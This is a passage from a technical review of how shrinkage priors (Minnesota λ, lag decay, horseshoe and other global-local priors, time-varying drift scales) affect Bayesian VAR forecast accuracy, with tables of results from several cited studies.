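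The selected value of λ was 0.15 every time. The RMSFE fell by 1.41% on average over all variables and horizons, with larger gains for the federal funds rate, the ten-year bond yield and an index of supplier delivery times. Few forecasts got worse. The log predictive score rose by about 0.005 per forecast. When Carriero and colleagues estimated the model on a moving window of 11 years instead, λ was 0.15 at 86% of the dates and 0.2 at the rest. In a seven-variable version, λ was 0.2 throughout, the same as the benchmark.

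Other decisions made more difference. These are the average effects on the RMSFE of departing from the benchmark:

| Change to the benchmark | Change in RMSFE |
|---|---|
| Choose λ by marginal likelihood | −1.4% |
| Choose the number of lags by marginal likelihood | −3.0% |
| Choose both | −3.3% |
| Use growth rates instead of levels | −0.4% |
| Treat shocks to different variables as unrelated | +10.6% |

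The lag length with the highest marginal likelihood was three for the first quarter of the forecast dates, four for the second quarter and 13 for the second half. Keeping 13 lags but letting the prior tighten faster at longer lags worked about as well. The best lag exponent d fell gradually from 1.5 to 1.2, staying above the benchmark of 1. In Chan, Jacobi and Zhu's 18-variable quarterly model, the improvement also came mainly from a higher d, while λ hardly changed. In both cases the conventional λ was about right, but the conventional prior on distant lags was too loose.

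Including the long-run priors mattered far more than setting their exact tightness. Without them, the model in levels had an RMSFE relative to the benchmark about 11 percentage points worse than the model in growth rates. Choosing their tightness together with λ improved accuracy slightly less than choosing the number of lags alone.

Results were similar in smaller data sets for Canada, France and the UK, each with nine variables. Choosing λ improved about 90% of the forecasts for both Canada and the UK, with median gains of 1.15% and 0.83%. It helped more than choosing the number of lags in Canada and France, but less in the UK. Carriero and colleagues conclude that conventional values reduce forecast accuracy only slightly in ordinary macroeconomic data, although they do not assume this would hold with 50 or 100 variables.

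### Why the two results differ

The 20% from Giannone and colleagues is the worst case among several variables and horizons, while the 1.41% from Carriero and colleagues is an average. The 20% is also an increase in MSFE, equivalent to a 9.5% increase in RMSFE, while the 1.41% is a reduction in RMSFE, equivalent to a 2.8% reduction in MSFE.

In the monthly data, the conventional λ was also close to the best one. Using 0.2 when 0.15 is best should raise the MSFE by at most about 8%, according to the earlier approximation for small changes in λ, and by less if noise accounts for most of the forecast error. The 2.8% increase is consistent with this. The comparison does not indicate how much a λ of 0.03 or 1 would have raised the MSFE.

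For models of similar size, the results hardly conflict. Fixed values did about as well as estimated ones with 22 quarterly variables and almost as well with 18 monthly variables. The 20% loss occurred in the models with three and seven variables. If 0.2 suits a large model and the best λ is higher with fewer variables, then 0.2 was probably too tight for the smaller models.

The results for the seven-variable models remain hard to reconcile, since selecting λ by marginal likelihood gave exactly 0.2 in the monthly one. Giannone and colleagues estimated several settings at once, so some of their gain may have come from the prior residual variances or the long-run priors instead of λ. Their quarterly samples were also shorter, starting at 64 observations.

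### Own lags and other variables' lags

Both studies used the kind of prior that gives exact formulas but fixes θ at 1. Such a prior must treat past inflation equally tightly in the inflation equation, where it is an own lag, and in the growth equation, where it is another variable's lag.

Chan (2021), in *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs*, measured the cost of this restriction. The data were 15 US quarterly series from 1959 to 2019, mostly as growth rates, in VARs with four lags. Chan used three models in which the size of shocks changes over time. One scales all the shocks up and down together and allows only a single λ. The other two let the volatility of each variable move separately, one of them using a few common factors, and they allow separate scales for own lags and other variables' lags. The fixed values in these two models are Litterman's,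 with prior standard deviations of 0.2 for own first lags and 0.04 for others. The table gives log marginal likelihoods, where higher is better:

| Volatility | Two scales, estimated | Two scales, fixed | One scale, estimated | One scale, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all variables | – | – | −6,618 | −6,702 |
| Separate for each variable | −6,443 | −6,474 | −6,620 | – |
| Separate, with common factors | −6,454 | −6,491 | −6,658 | – |

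With separate volatilities, using one scale instead of two lowered the score by 177 or 204 log points, while using fixed values instead of estimated ones lowered it by 31 or 37. Over roughly 240 quarters, 177 points is about 0.74 per quarter for the 15 variables jointly, and 31 points is about 0.13. Fixing both scales at Litterman's values worked much better than estimating a single scale. With only one scale, the model with separate volatilities did no better than the common-volatility model, which scored −6,618.

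Chan's estimates also show which coefficients need more shrinkage as a model grows. The table gives the square roots of the variances Chan reports, to match the scale of λ. The single scale comes from the common-volatility model, and the other two come from the model with a separate volatility for each variable.

| Variables | Single scale | Own lags | Other variables' lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.057 |
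| 15 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.004 |

When the model grew from seven to 30 variables, the scale for own lags fell by only a fifth, while the scale for other variables' lags fell more than tenfold. A single λ applies to both, so in a large model it shrinks own lags more than the data support. The estimates for own lags and for the single scale are also well above 0.2. This may be why fixing the single scale lost as much as 84 points here, even though replacing 0.2 gained so little in the monthly data.

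These are marginal likelihoods, so they measure joint forecasts one quarter ahead. Chan also ran a forecasting test from 1975 onwards, but it compared the volatility models and not the priors alone. With 15 variables, the two models with separate scales had total log scores of −4,612 and −4,604 one quarter ahead, against −4,764 for the model with a single λ. Four quarters ahead, the single-λ model did better, with −5,631 against −5,821 and −5,772. This reversal was much larger with 30 variables. A model with a higher marginal likelihood therefore does not necessarily forecast better a year ahead.

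Point forecasts give weaker support for a second scale. Carriero and colleagues tried Litterman's original approach, which tightens the prior on other variables' lags with θ = 0.2 but treats shocks to different variables as unrelated. Its RMSFE was 0.9% higher than the benchmark's, compared with 10.6% higher when θ was 1 and shocks were still treated as unrelated. Tightening the prior on other variables' lags therefore helped a great deal, but only enough to offset the harm from treating shocks as unrelated. Carriero and colleagues did not combine θ = 0.2 with related shocks because that would have required too much computation for a model of that size.

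### Small models with a well-chosen λ

If λ has to suit the model's size, a comparison of small and large VARs also depends on how the researcher sets λ. Giannone, Reichlin and Banbura found that large VARs forecast better than small ones, but their three-variable model had no shrinkage. Siriprapanukul argued that the lack of shrinkage biased the comparison and repeated it on the same kind of data, monthly US series from 1959 to 2003. Each model had 13 lags and used the latest ten years of data, so the three-variable model had 40 coefficients per equation to estimate from 120 observations.

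The first test applied the same three values of λ to every model. These are the MSFEs for 1971 to 2003 relative to a random walk, averaged over employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate:

| Variables | One month: λ = 0.035 | λ = 0.108 | λ = 0.262 | One year: λ = 0.035 | λ = 0.108 | λ = 0.262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
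| 20 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 131 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

Without shrinkage, the figure for three variables was 1.16 at one month and 1.35 at one year, so any of these values of λ was far better than no shrinkage. Across the grid, where λ changes by a factor of 7.5, the MSFE varied by 8% to 10% with three variables and by 22% with 131. This is direct evidence that the exact λ matters more in a large model, as the loss calculations predict. The large model did best with the tightest prior at both horizons.

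The accuracy ranking of the four model sizes changed with λ. At λ = 0.262, the largest model had no advantage one month ahead and was the least accurate one year ahead. A researcher who used that value throughout would have concluded that extra variables do not help.

In a fairer test, Siriprapanukul chose λ separately for each model and horizon using forecasts for 1971 to 1980, then evaluated forecasts for 1981 to 2003. The average relative MSFEs were:

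| Months ahead | 3 variables, no shrinkage | 3 variables, λ chosen | 131 variables, fit target | 131 variables, λ chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 1.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The large model was still more accurate at horizons up to six months, but most of its apparent advantage had come from the small model's lack of shrinkage. At one year the two were equally accurate. In the largest model, the fit target also did slightly better than choosing λ from ten years of forecasts, so it does not always perform as poorly as it did in the quarterly data of Giannone and colleagues.

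Siriprapanukul then let λ change over time. Choosing λ again every ten years made almost no difference. Adjusting it slightly each month also did little in most cases, but the relative MSFE fell from 0.99 to 0.85 with 131 variables at the one-year horizon and from 0.74 to 0.66 with 20 variables at the six-month horizon. These gains partly reflect hindsight, because Siriprapanukul tried several versions of the adjustment rule and reported the one that worked best.

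### Data from 2020 onwards

The pandemic affects shrinkage even if the forecaster leaves λ unchanged. In the growth example, suppose that growth falls to eight points below its average in one quarter and rises to seven points above it in the next. This pair of quarters raises the sum of squared deviations from 20 to 84. With λ at 0.2, the weight on the data rises from 0.44 to 0.77 and the estimate of β falls from 0.27 to −0.40. The rebound counts for more in the estimate than five years of ordinary data, and the prior is too weak to offset it.

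The same problem occurs in real models. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021) found in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models* that the estimated coefficients of VARs for euro area inflation changed notably once the sample included the pandemic. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022) found in *Pandemic Priors* that a few extreme months distorted the estimated persistence of US series and so affected the forecasts.

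The Minnesota prior can also change while λ stays fixed, because its σ̂ terms are estimated from the data. Hartwig (2021), in *Bayesian VARs and Prior Calibration in Times of COVID-19*, warned that updating them mechanically may make the estimates unstable. Suppose a series has residuals with a standard deviation of 0.3 over 200 quarters and then one residual of 9. Its σ̂ rises to 0.70. In the equations for other variables, the prior on this series' lags becomes less than half as wide, and in its own equation the prior on other variables' lags becomes more than twice as wide. A forecaster who reports a constant λ of 0.2 has therefore still changed the shrinkage on many coefficients. Calculating σ̂ from data up to 2019 would avoid this change.

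Several remedies reduce the influence of the extreme observations. Cascaldi-Garcia extends the Minnesota prior with a separate dummy variable for each pandemic month. The *Pandemic Priors* project page describes a later version that lets the forecaster choose how much to learn from those months, which adds another shrinkage setting. Bobeica and Hartwig recommend fat-tailed shocks, which make a very large residual less improbable and so less influential. The published version of Hartwig's paper (2022) adds that the choice among such error distributions matters less for forecasting when the VAR contains many variables.

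A forecaster can also leave the extreme months out. *Realtime Forecasting with a Standard Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* tests this with 11 US series and a Minnesota prior. The forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but later ones were as accurate as the median professional forecast. However, *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* reports that treating outliers as missing data makes the predictive densities strikingly narrow, because the model then ignores the chance of another outlier.

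There is less evidence on λ itself for these years. The joint search by Sengupta and colleagues, which favoured the conventional 0.2 for 12-month forecasts, used data up to March 2024. In *Replication*, the software company Aptech reran *Large Bayesian VARs* on US monthly data up to January 2026 and found that accuracy held up as the model grew from three to 68 variables, provided the prior shrank the coefficients enough. Neither study isolates how much a wrong λ reduces forecast accuracy after 2020, so estimates of that loss still come from calmer periods, when a few months could not outweigh decades of data.

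## Priors that estimate a separate shrinkage level for each coefficient

A VAR with one λ for own lags and another for other variables' lags treats all the coefficients in each group alike. In Chan's 30-variable model, the estimated scale for other variables' lags was 0.004, which would pull even the rare important coefficient in that group almost to zero. Global-local priors give each coefficient its own scale in addition to one that all coefficients share, and the model estimates both from the data. The forecaster has to choose a prior for the shared scale instead of choosing λ.

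### The horseshoe

The best-known global-local prior is the horseshoe, which Carvalho, Polson and Scott introduced in 2009. For coefficient j,

$$\beta_j\sim N(0,\lambda_j^2),\qquad \lambda_j=\tau\,\eta_j,\qquad \eta_j\sim C^+(0,1),\qquad \tau\sim C^+(0,\tau_0).$$

The prior standard deviation λ_j is the product of the shared scale τ and the coefficient's own scale η_j. C⁺(0, s) is a half-Cauchy distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has a very heavy tail. Its median is s, but 0.6% of draws exceed 100s.

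A small τ therefore pulls most coefficients nearly to zero, but the few with a very large η_j shrink very little. If τ is 0.0037 and the least squares estimates have a standard error of 0.07, a coefficient with η_j = 1 keeps 0.3% of its least squares estimate, and one with η_j = 100 keeps 97%. Under a normal prior with a single λ, both would keep the same share.

The model estimates τ, but the forecaster still has to set τ₀, the scale of its prior. The usual choice is one.

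### The implied number of active coefficients

Piironen and Vehtari (2016), in *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter in the Horseshoe*, translated τ into the number of coefficients that escape shrinkage. Suppose a regression has n observations, noise variance σ² and D uncorrelated predictors with variance one. Each least squares estimate has error variance σ²/n, so the weight on the data for coefficient j is

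$$w_j=\frac{a^2\eta_j^2}{1+a^2\eta_j^2},\qquad a=\frac{\tau\sqrt n}{\sigma}.$$

Under the horseshoe, most of these weights are close to zero or one, so their sum is roughly the number of active coefficients. Averaging one weight over the half-Cauchy distribution of η_j gives

$$E(w_j)=\frac2\pi\int_0^\infty\frac{a^2\eta^2}{(1+a^2\eta^2)(1+\eta^2)}\,d\eta=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The integral splits into two simpler fractions, each of which integrates to an arctangent. The expected number of active coefficients is then Da/(1 + a). Setting this equal to a prior guess p₀ and solving for τ gives

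$$\tau=\frac{p_0}{D-p_0}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 predictors, 200 observations and σ = 1, a shared scale of 1 implies about 93 active coefficients. A forecaster who expects five needs a shared scale of about 0.0037.

A half-Cauchy prior with τ₀ = 1 gives such small values of τ very little probability. Half of its probability is on values that imply more than 93 active coefficients, and only 0.2% is on values that imply five or fewer. With τ₀ = 0.0037, the median τ implies five active coefficients, and there is still a 3% chance that τ implies more than 50.

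The formula also shows that τ should be proportional to σ/√n. A value of τ that implies five active coefficients out of 100 with 80 quarters of data implies more than eight with 240 quarters. In a recursive evaluation, a fixed prior on τ therefore implies a larger model as the sample grows. Dividing the outcome by ten while leaving a small τ unchanged also raises the implied number of active coefficients almost tenfold.

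### Too large or too small a shared scale

When τ₀ is too large and the data contain little information about τ, the prior leaves too many coefficients almost unshrunk. Piironen and Vehtari found this in an ovarian cancer data set with 54 patients and 1,536 predictors. With τ₀ = 1, the posterior for τ looked much like its prior, and some coefficients in the logistic regression reached the hundreds. Many of the predictors were correlated, as macroeconomic series are, so models with very different numbers of active coefficients could fit about equally well.

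They also measured accuracy on four cancer data sets, using 50 random splits into training and test data. A wide range of guesses for the number of active coefficients gave better log predictive scores than τ₀ = 1. With τ₀ = 1, the horseshoe did worse than the lasso on two of the four data sets.

A guess that is too small shrinks useful coefficients too much. In predictions of corn sample properties from 700 measurements, very small guesses gave poor results for some properties, even with a half-Cauchy prior on τ. A half-normal prior did worse than the half-Cauchy when the guess was too small, because its thin tail keeps τ from rising far above τ₀.

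Setting τ from a correct guess of the number of active coefficients can still shrink real effects too much, as Piironen and Vehtari (2017) showed with simulated data in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*. They estimated 400 values from one observation each, with noise that had a standard deviation of one. Twenty of the true values were equal to A and the rest were zero. Fixing τ at the value that implies 20 active coefficients gave clearly the lowest error of the three priors they tried when A was well above 4, but the highest when A was 4. When A is 4, about three of the 20 real effects are likely to have observations below 3, while about 17 of the 380 pure-noise observations are likely to exceed 2 in size. Because of this overlap, the model treats some of the noise as active and shrinks the real effects too much.

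Their remedy for unshrunk large coefficients is the regularized horseshoe, which limits every prior standard deviation to a maximum c:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_j^2}=\frac{1}{\tau^2\eta_j^2}+\frac{1}{c^2}.$$

Accuracy depended less on τ₀ in two of the cancer data sets, but choosing τ₀ carefully still helped in the other two. The forecaster also has to choose c or a prior for it, and the prior used for c was probably too tight in one data set.

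The choice of τ₀ matters less when the data are clear. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) estimates the sum of squares of a set of true values, one equal to 10 and the rest zero, and reports very similar posteriors for τ₀ = 0.5, 1 and 5. But one very strong effect dominates that sum, and this tenfold range is narrow compared with the roughly 270-fold range from 0.0037 to 1.

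### Five kinds of prior in a 21-variable VAR

*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (Gruber and Kastner, 2023) compares the Minnesota prior with the horseshoe and three other global-local priors. The normal-gamma prior draws the variance of each coefficient from a gamma distribution. The Dirichlet-Laplace prior uses a sharply peaked Laplace distribution for each coefficient and draws its scale from a gamma distribution. The R2D2 prior starts from a prior on R², the share of variation that the model explains. These three priors have a shape setting that controls how strongly they concentrate near zero. The horseshoe has no such setting, but Gruber and Kastner fixed τ₀ at one.

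Gruber and Kastner used 21 quarterly US series from 1959 to early 2020, mostly as growth rates. Their model has four lags, which gives 1,764 lag coefficients, and the size of its shocks can change over time. They refitted it each quarter on all the data so far and scored the joint density forecast for the next quarter. The paper says in one place that the forecasts start in 1980 and in another that they start in 1990, so there are either 161 or 121 forecasts.

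They also tested grouped versions of the global-local priors. These have two shared scales at each lag, one for own lags and one for other variables' lags, so a model with four lags has eight. The table gives total log predictive scores relative to a Minnesota prior with four lags and fixed scales of 0.4 for own lags and 0.063 for other variables' lags. For the grouped versions of the last three priors, they also estimated the shape settings.

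| Prior on the coefficients | 1 lag | 2 lags | 3 lags | 4 lags | 5 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed scales | −63.4 | −18.8 | −8.0 | 0 | −10.5 |
| Minnesota, estimated scales | −46.5 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Horseshoe | −55.6 | −18.8 | −7.1 | −39.4 | −39.5 |
| Normal-gamma | −35.4 | 12.2 | 18.8 | −4.1 | −12.7 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace | −39.6 | 10.9 | 24.5 | 2.7 | −7.7 |
| R2D2 | −45.8 | 5.1 | 15.7 | 7.1 | −14.7 |
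| Horseshoe, grouped | −26.0 | 23.6 | 40.4 | 54.3 | 41.8 |
| Normal-gamma, grouped | −24.7 | 37.6 | 28.1 | 8.7 | −24.8 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace, grouped | −29.6 | 36.9 | 26.8 | 11.6 | −29.4 |
| R2D2, grouped | −17.7 | 44.4 | 32.6 | 13.3 | −7.4 |

The grouped horseshoe had the highest score and was the most robust to the number of lags. Its score stayed above 40 with three, four and five lags, while the grouped Dirichlet-Laplace prior's score fell from 36.9 with two lags to −29.4 with five. Without groups, the horseshoe scored lower than the fixed Minnesota prior at four and five lags. Individual scales were therefore not enough to replace the distinction between a variable's own lags and other variables' lags.

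Estimating the two Minnesota scales raised the score at every lag length, by 17 to 27 points. At four lags, the gain was 0.11 to 0.15 per quarter for all the series together, about the same as in Chan's 15-variable comparison.

The effect of estimating the shape setting varied much more. These are the changes in score compared with fixing it:

| Prior | One shared scale, 2 lags | One shared scale, 5 lags | Grouped, 2 lags | Grouped, 5 lags |
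|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-gamma | −4.1 | −45.9 | 23.5 | −4.5 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace | 10.6 | −54.0 | – | – |
| R2D2 | 6.4 | −25.9 | 38.9 | −1.3 |

The losses at five lags may come partly from the prior that Gruber and Kastner put on the shape setting. That prior was fairly flat between 0.001 and 1, whereas the fixed values at five lags were below 0.01, so the prior favoured much weaker concentration near zero than the fixed values did.

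The best prior also depended on the period. The Minnesota prior with estimated scales was competitive until the 2007–2008 financial crisis, but the grouped global-local priors did much better afterwards. Gruber and Kastner then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to priors with a better recent record. This average was practically never worse than any single prior.

Their simulations suggest why no prior is always the most accurate. With 20 variables, 200 observations and most coefficients on other variables' lags set to zero, the estimated Minnesota prior's coefficient errors were 2.3 times as large as the grouped horseshoe's. When most of those coefficients were small but not zero, the Minnesota prior's errors were 5% smaller than the horseshoe's.

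### The prior on links between shocks

A VAR also needs a prior for the covariances of its shocks. Gruber and Kastner wrote the shock to variable i in quarter t as

$$\varepsilon_{it}=-\sum_{j<i}u_{ji}\,\varepsilon_{jt}+\xi_{it},$$

where the ξ terms are unrelated to each other. The vector u collects all the coefficients u_ji, which describe how the shock to each variable depends on the same quarter's shocks to the variables listed before it. With 21 variables, u has 210 elements. It contains neither lag coefficients nor the variances of the shocks.

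In the main comparison, u had a horseshoe prior. Gruber and Kastner then tried a vague normal prior with a variance of 10 for every element, and a normal prior with one estimated variance for all of them. These are the scores with four lags, on the same scale as before:

| Prior on the lag coefficients | Horseshoe on u | Vague prior on u | One estimated variance for u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed scales | 0 | −61.5 | −88.6 |
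| Minnesota, estimated scales | 18.5 | −50.2 | −77.5 |
| Horseshoe | −39.4 | −98.0 | −110.3 |
| Horseshoe, grouped | 54.3 | −17.3 | −38.1 |
| R2D2, grouped | 13.3 | −57.8 | −58.1 |

In all the models Gruber and Kastner tested, the vague prior on u, the links between shocks, worsened forecasts by 39 to 105 points. The fixed Minnesota prior with a horseshoe on u did better than the grouped horseshoe with a vague prior on u, so the prior on the 210 links could matter more than the prior on the 1,764 lag coefficients. The prior with one estimated variance for all the links usually did even worse than the vague one. Gruber and Kastner infer that a few links are strong and that a single variance shrinks them too much.

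They suggest that a vague prior on u partly explains why an earlier study by Huber and Feldkircher found the Minnesota prior weaker than global-local priors. In the table, however, the vague prior reduces every score by a broadly similar amount, so it could explain the earlier ranking only if the competing models had a better prior on u.

In the three-variable VAR of Chan, Jacobi and Zhu, by contrast, the error-covariance setting hardly affected the forecasts. A rough calculation suggests that model size could account for much of the difference. If a model estimates k unnecessary coefficients with a vague prior, and the sample grows from T₀ to T₁ quarters over the evaluation, the expected loss in total log score is about

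$$\frac{k}{2}\log\frac{T_1}{T_0}.$$

This gives between 70 and 115 points for 210 elements of u, depending on when the forecasts began, and less than two points for the three elements in a three-variable model. The observed losses are about as large as the number of elements would suggest. But that number cannot explain why the losses grew with the number of lags, because u has the same length however many lags the model has.

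The two studies also measured different things. Chan and colleagues calculated how a small change in the setting moves point forecasts, which depend only indirectly on the shock covariances. Gruber and Kastner made a large change and scored the joint density of all the series, which depends directly on those covariances. The models also differ, because the small VAR has a constant covariance matrix.

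The form of the covariance matrix is probably not the whole explanation. The matrix was also constant in the 18-variable VAR that Chan, Jacobi and Zhu studied later, yet choosing its settings along with the others raised the joint log score by 0.13 per forecast. A clearer test would vary the prior on u in a three-variable version of Gruber and Kastner's model and score its joint density forecasts.

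### How far forecasts depend on the prior for the shared scale

Katz and Weiss (2025), in *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models*, compared the horseshoe with a Laplace prior, a normal prior and two non-Bayesian methods, one of them ridge regression. They simulated 50 data sets for each of three cases, fitted the models to 180 observations and forecast the next 20 one step at a time. In every case only the first lag mattered, and most of its coefficients were zero. The average RMSFEs were:

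| Variables and fitted lags | Horseshoe | Laplace | Normal | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, 4 lags | 0.211 | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| 20 variables, 1 lag | 0.325 | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| 20 variables, 4 lags | 0.342 | 0.404 | 0.418 | 0.366 |

The choice of prior made almost no difference until the model had many variables and three unnecessary lags. Then the normal prior's error was 22% higher than the horseshoe's. But the normal prior's standard deviation was fixed at one, which in these data leaves about 99% of the weight on the least squares estimate if the predictors are unrelated. The result therefore mostly shows the benefit of strong shrinkage over almost none, and the difference would have been smaller if the normal prior had used a well-chosen λ.

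The horseshoe gave better forecasts, but some of its estimates were unreliable. In the largest model, its 95% intervals contained the true value for practically all the zero coefficients but only 86% of the nonzero ones.

Katz and Weiss also forecast four Canadian series with 1 to 12 lags. The horseshoe prior had an average RMSFE of 0.51, compared with 0.63 for the normal prior and 0.56 for ridge regression. This is weak evidence because the test period was only the four quarters of 2000.

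Katz and Weiss fixed τ₀ at one throughout, as did Gruber and Kastner. Follett and Yu (2017), in *Achieving Parsimony in Bayesian VARs with the Horseshoe Prior*, used the same value, with a separate scale shared by the coefficients in each equation, and did not explore other choices. Arashi (2026), in *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors*, still uses this default, both for the coefficients and for the links between errors, in a model applied to US macroeconomic data and stock returns.

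The simulations give some reason to think this default does little harm in a large VAR. In the 20-variable model with four lags, τ = 1 implies that more than 90% of the coefficients are active. Yet the horseshoe's error on the zero coefficients was only a sixth of the normal prior's, so the data must have moved τ far below one. All 1,600 coefficients in that model share one τ and provide information about it. The ovarian cancer data, with one equation and 54 patients, provided far less information about τ. By the same reasoning, a VAR with a separate τ for each equation should depend more on τ₀.

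Huber and Koop (2021), in *Subspace Shrinkage in Conjugate Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, found that a seemingly neutral prior on a shared setting can hurt forecasts even in a large VAR. Their prior shrinks the VAR towards a factor model, which summarises many series with a few common components. In its simplest version, the fitted values are

$$\omega\times\text{factor model}+(1-\omega)\times\text{unrestricted VAR},$$

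and the model estimates the weight ω. A non-informative prior on ω could lead to poor forecasts in large VARs, because it left too much probability on small values of ω, for which the fit is close to that of a VAR with no shrinkage.

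## How much the coefficients may change over time

The VAR models discussed so far have constant coefficients, so a forecast for 2015 assumes the economy still responds to its past as it did in 1965. In a time-varying parameter model, the coefficients can change from one quarter to the next. The forecaster then needs a prior for the size of those changes, and this prior determines how quickly the model discounts old data.

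### A slowly moving mean

The local-level model has one drifting coefficient, the mean μ of the series:

$$y_t=\mu_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_t.$$

The setting is q, the variance of the drift η divided by the variance of the noise ε. If q is zero, the mean is constant and the best forecast is the average of all past data. If q is positive, the forecast m moves by a fraction K of the newest forecast error:

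$$m_t=m_{t-1}+K(y_t-m_{t-1}).$$

After many periods this fraction settles at

$$K=\frac{p}{1+p},\qquad p=\frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}.$$

Here p is the forecaster's uncertainty about the next mean, as a multiple of the noise variance. Each observation reduces p to p/(1+p), drift then adds q, and the formula gives the value of p at which these two changes cancel out. An observation j periods old has weight K(1−K)^j, so the model's memory is roughly 1/K periods.

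| q | K | Memory in periods | Share of a sudden break still missing from the forecast after 8 periods | Rise in MSFE if the mean is really constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 32 | 78% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 11 | 45% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 4 | 8% | 15.6% |

With a small q, the forecasts are still badly off two years after a break in quarterly data. With a large q, they follow noise. If the mean really does drift, with a true ratio q₀, the MSFE in units of the noise variance is

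$$1+\frac{K^2+q_0}{K(2-K)}.$$

| True ratio q₀ | Forecaster uses q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 1.60 | 1.37 |

When the true ratio is 0.01, a tenfold mistake in either direction raises the MSFE by about 7%. Using 0.001 when the truth is 0.1 nearly doubles the MSFE, while the opposite mistake raises it by only 12%. This favours allowing some drift in a model with one coefficient. But in a large model, the errors from following noise add up across the coefficients.

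### The conventional setting for VARs

In a VAR, the coefficients usually follow the same kind of random walk:

$$\beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+\omega_t,\qquad \omega_t\sim N(0,\Omega).$$

A model with three variables and two lags has 21 coefficients in each quarter, so Ω has 231 free terms. The conventional prior for Ω comes from *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy* (Primiceri, 2005), which studied how US monetary policy had changed. The prior centres Ω near r²V, where V measures how uncertain the coefficients are in a training sample at the start of the data and r is a drift scale. Primiceri estimated r from a small set of candidate values, and many later researchers copied his estimate of 0.01 for the coefficients.

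This tight prior implies that a coefficient typically moves by around 1% of its training-sample standard error each quarter, and by only about 10% of a standard error over 100 quarters. In the local-level model with 40 training observations, r = 0.01 corresponds to q = 0.0000025 and a memory of more than 600 periods. Raising r to 0.1 shortens the memory to about 64 periods. The data can move Ω away from its prior value, but the prior still has a strong influence in samples of ordinary length.

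### Estimating the drift scale

Amir-Ahmadi, Matthes and Wang (2018), in *Choosing Prior Hyperparameters*, argue that researchers should estimate r for each data set. The method of Giannone and colleagues is hard to apply here because the marginal likelihood has no exact formula. But r affects the data only through Ω, so once the sampler has drawn Ω, the likelihood provides no further information about r. The program proposes a new value r* and accepts it with probability

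$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\Omega\mid r^*)\,p(r^*)}{p(\Omega\mid r)\,p(r)}\right).$$

Both densities are priors with known formulas, so the extra step takes almost no time.

They tested the method on forecasts, coefficient estimates and impulse responses. The first test used 100 simulated samples of 350 observations from a three-variable VAR whose coefficients rose and fell in waves. Compared with fixing r at 0.01, estimating r lowered the error of seven of the 12 coefficient paths by more than half, but it lowered the RMSFE by only about 7% on average. Fixing r at 0.1 gave almost the same forecasting gain. When the true coefficients were constant, estimating r changed the RMSFE by less than half a percent.

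In a simpler simulation with a single series, from *Appendices For Choosing Prior Hyperparameters* (2018), estimating r again improved the coefficient estimates more than the forecasts. When the coefficients followed a random walk, estimating r reduced the errors in their estimated paths by 30% and 37%, while the RMSFE changed by between +1% and −10%, depending on the horizon.

Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues then forecast growth, inflation and the short-term interest rate in the euro area, starting at the end of 2004. These are the RMSFEs relative to those with r = 0.01:

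| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, r estimated | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Growth, r = 0.1 | 0.59 | 2.76 | 2.63 | 9.42 |
| Inflation, r estimated | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Inflation, r = 0.1 | 1.61 | 2.27 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| Interest rate, r estimated | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Interest rate, r = 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.26 | 1.60 |

Estimating r improved only five of the 12 forecasts, mostly those for inflation, and made every interest rate forecast worse. Fixing r at 0.1 was much worse in most cases, even though it had worked well in the simulations. Some of the largest errors may come from explosive forecasts, because this test did not rule out unstable coefficients. The test also covered only 41 forecast dates, which included the financial crisis. A parallel test for the UK is harder to use because the paper's figures for growth and inflation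 are almost identical, probably due to a copying error.

The case for estimating r is stronger for outputs other than forecasts. In both economies, the estimated r for the lag coefficients was well below 0.01. These low values made the coefficient paths and long-run trends smoother, and usually narrowed the uncertainty bands around the effects of a monetary policy change. On updated US data, the estimate stayed close to Primiceri's. The best r also fell as the model grew from one variable to three, much as the best λ falls in larger VARs with constant coefficients.

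### Shrinking the drift to zero

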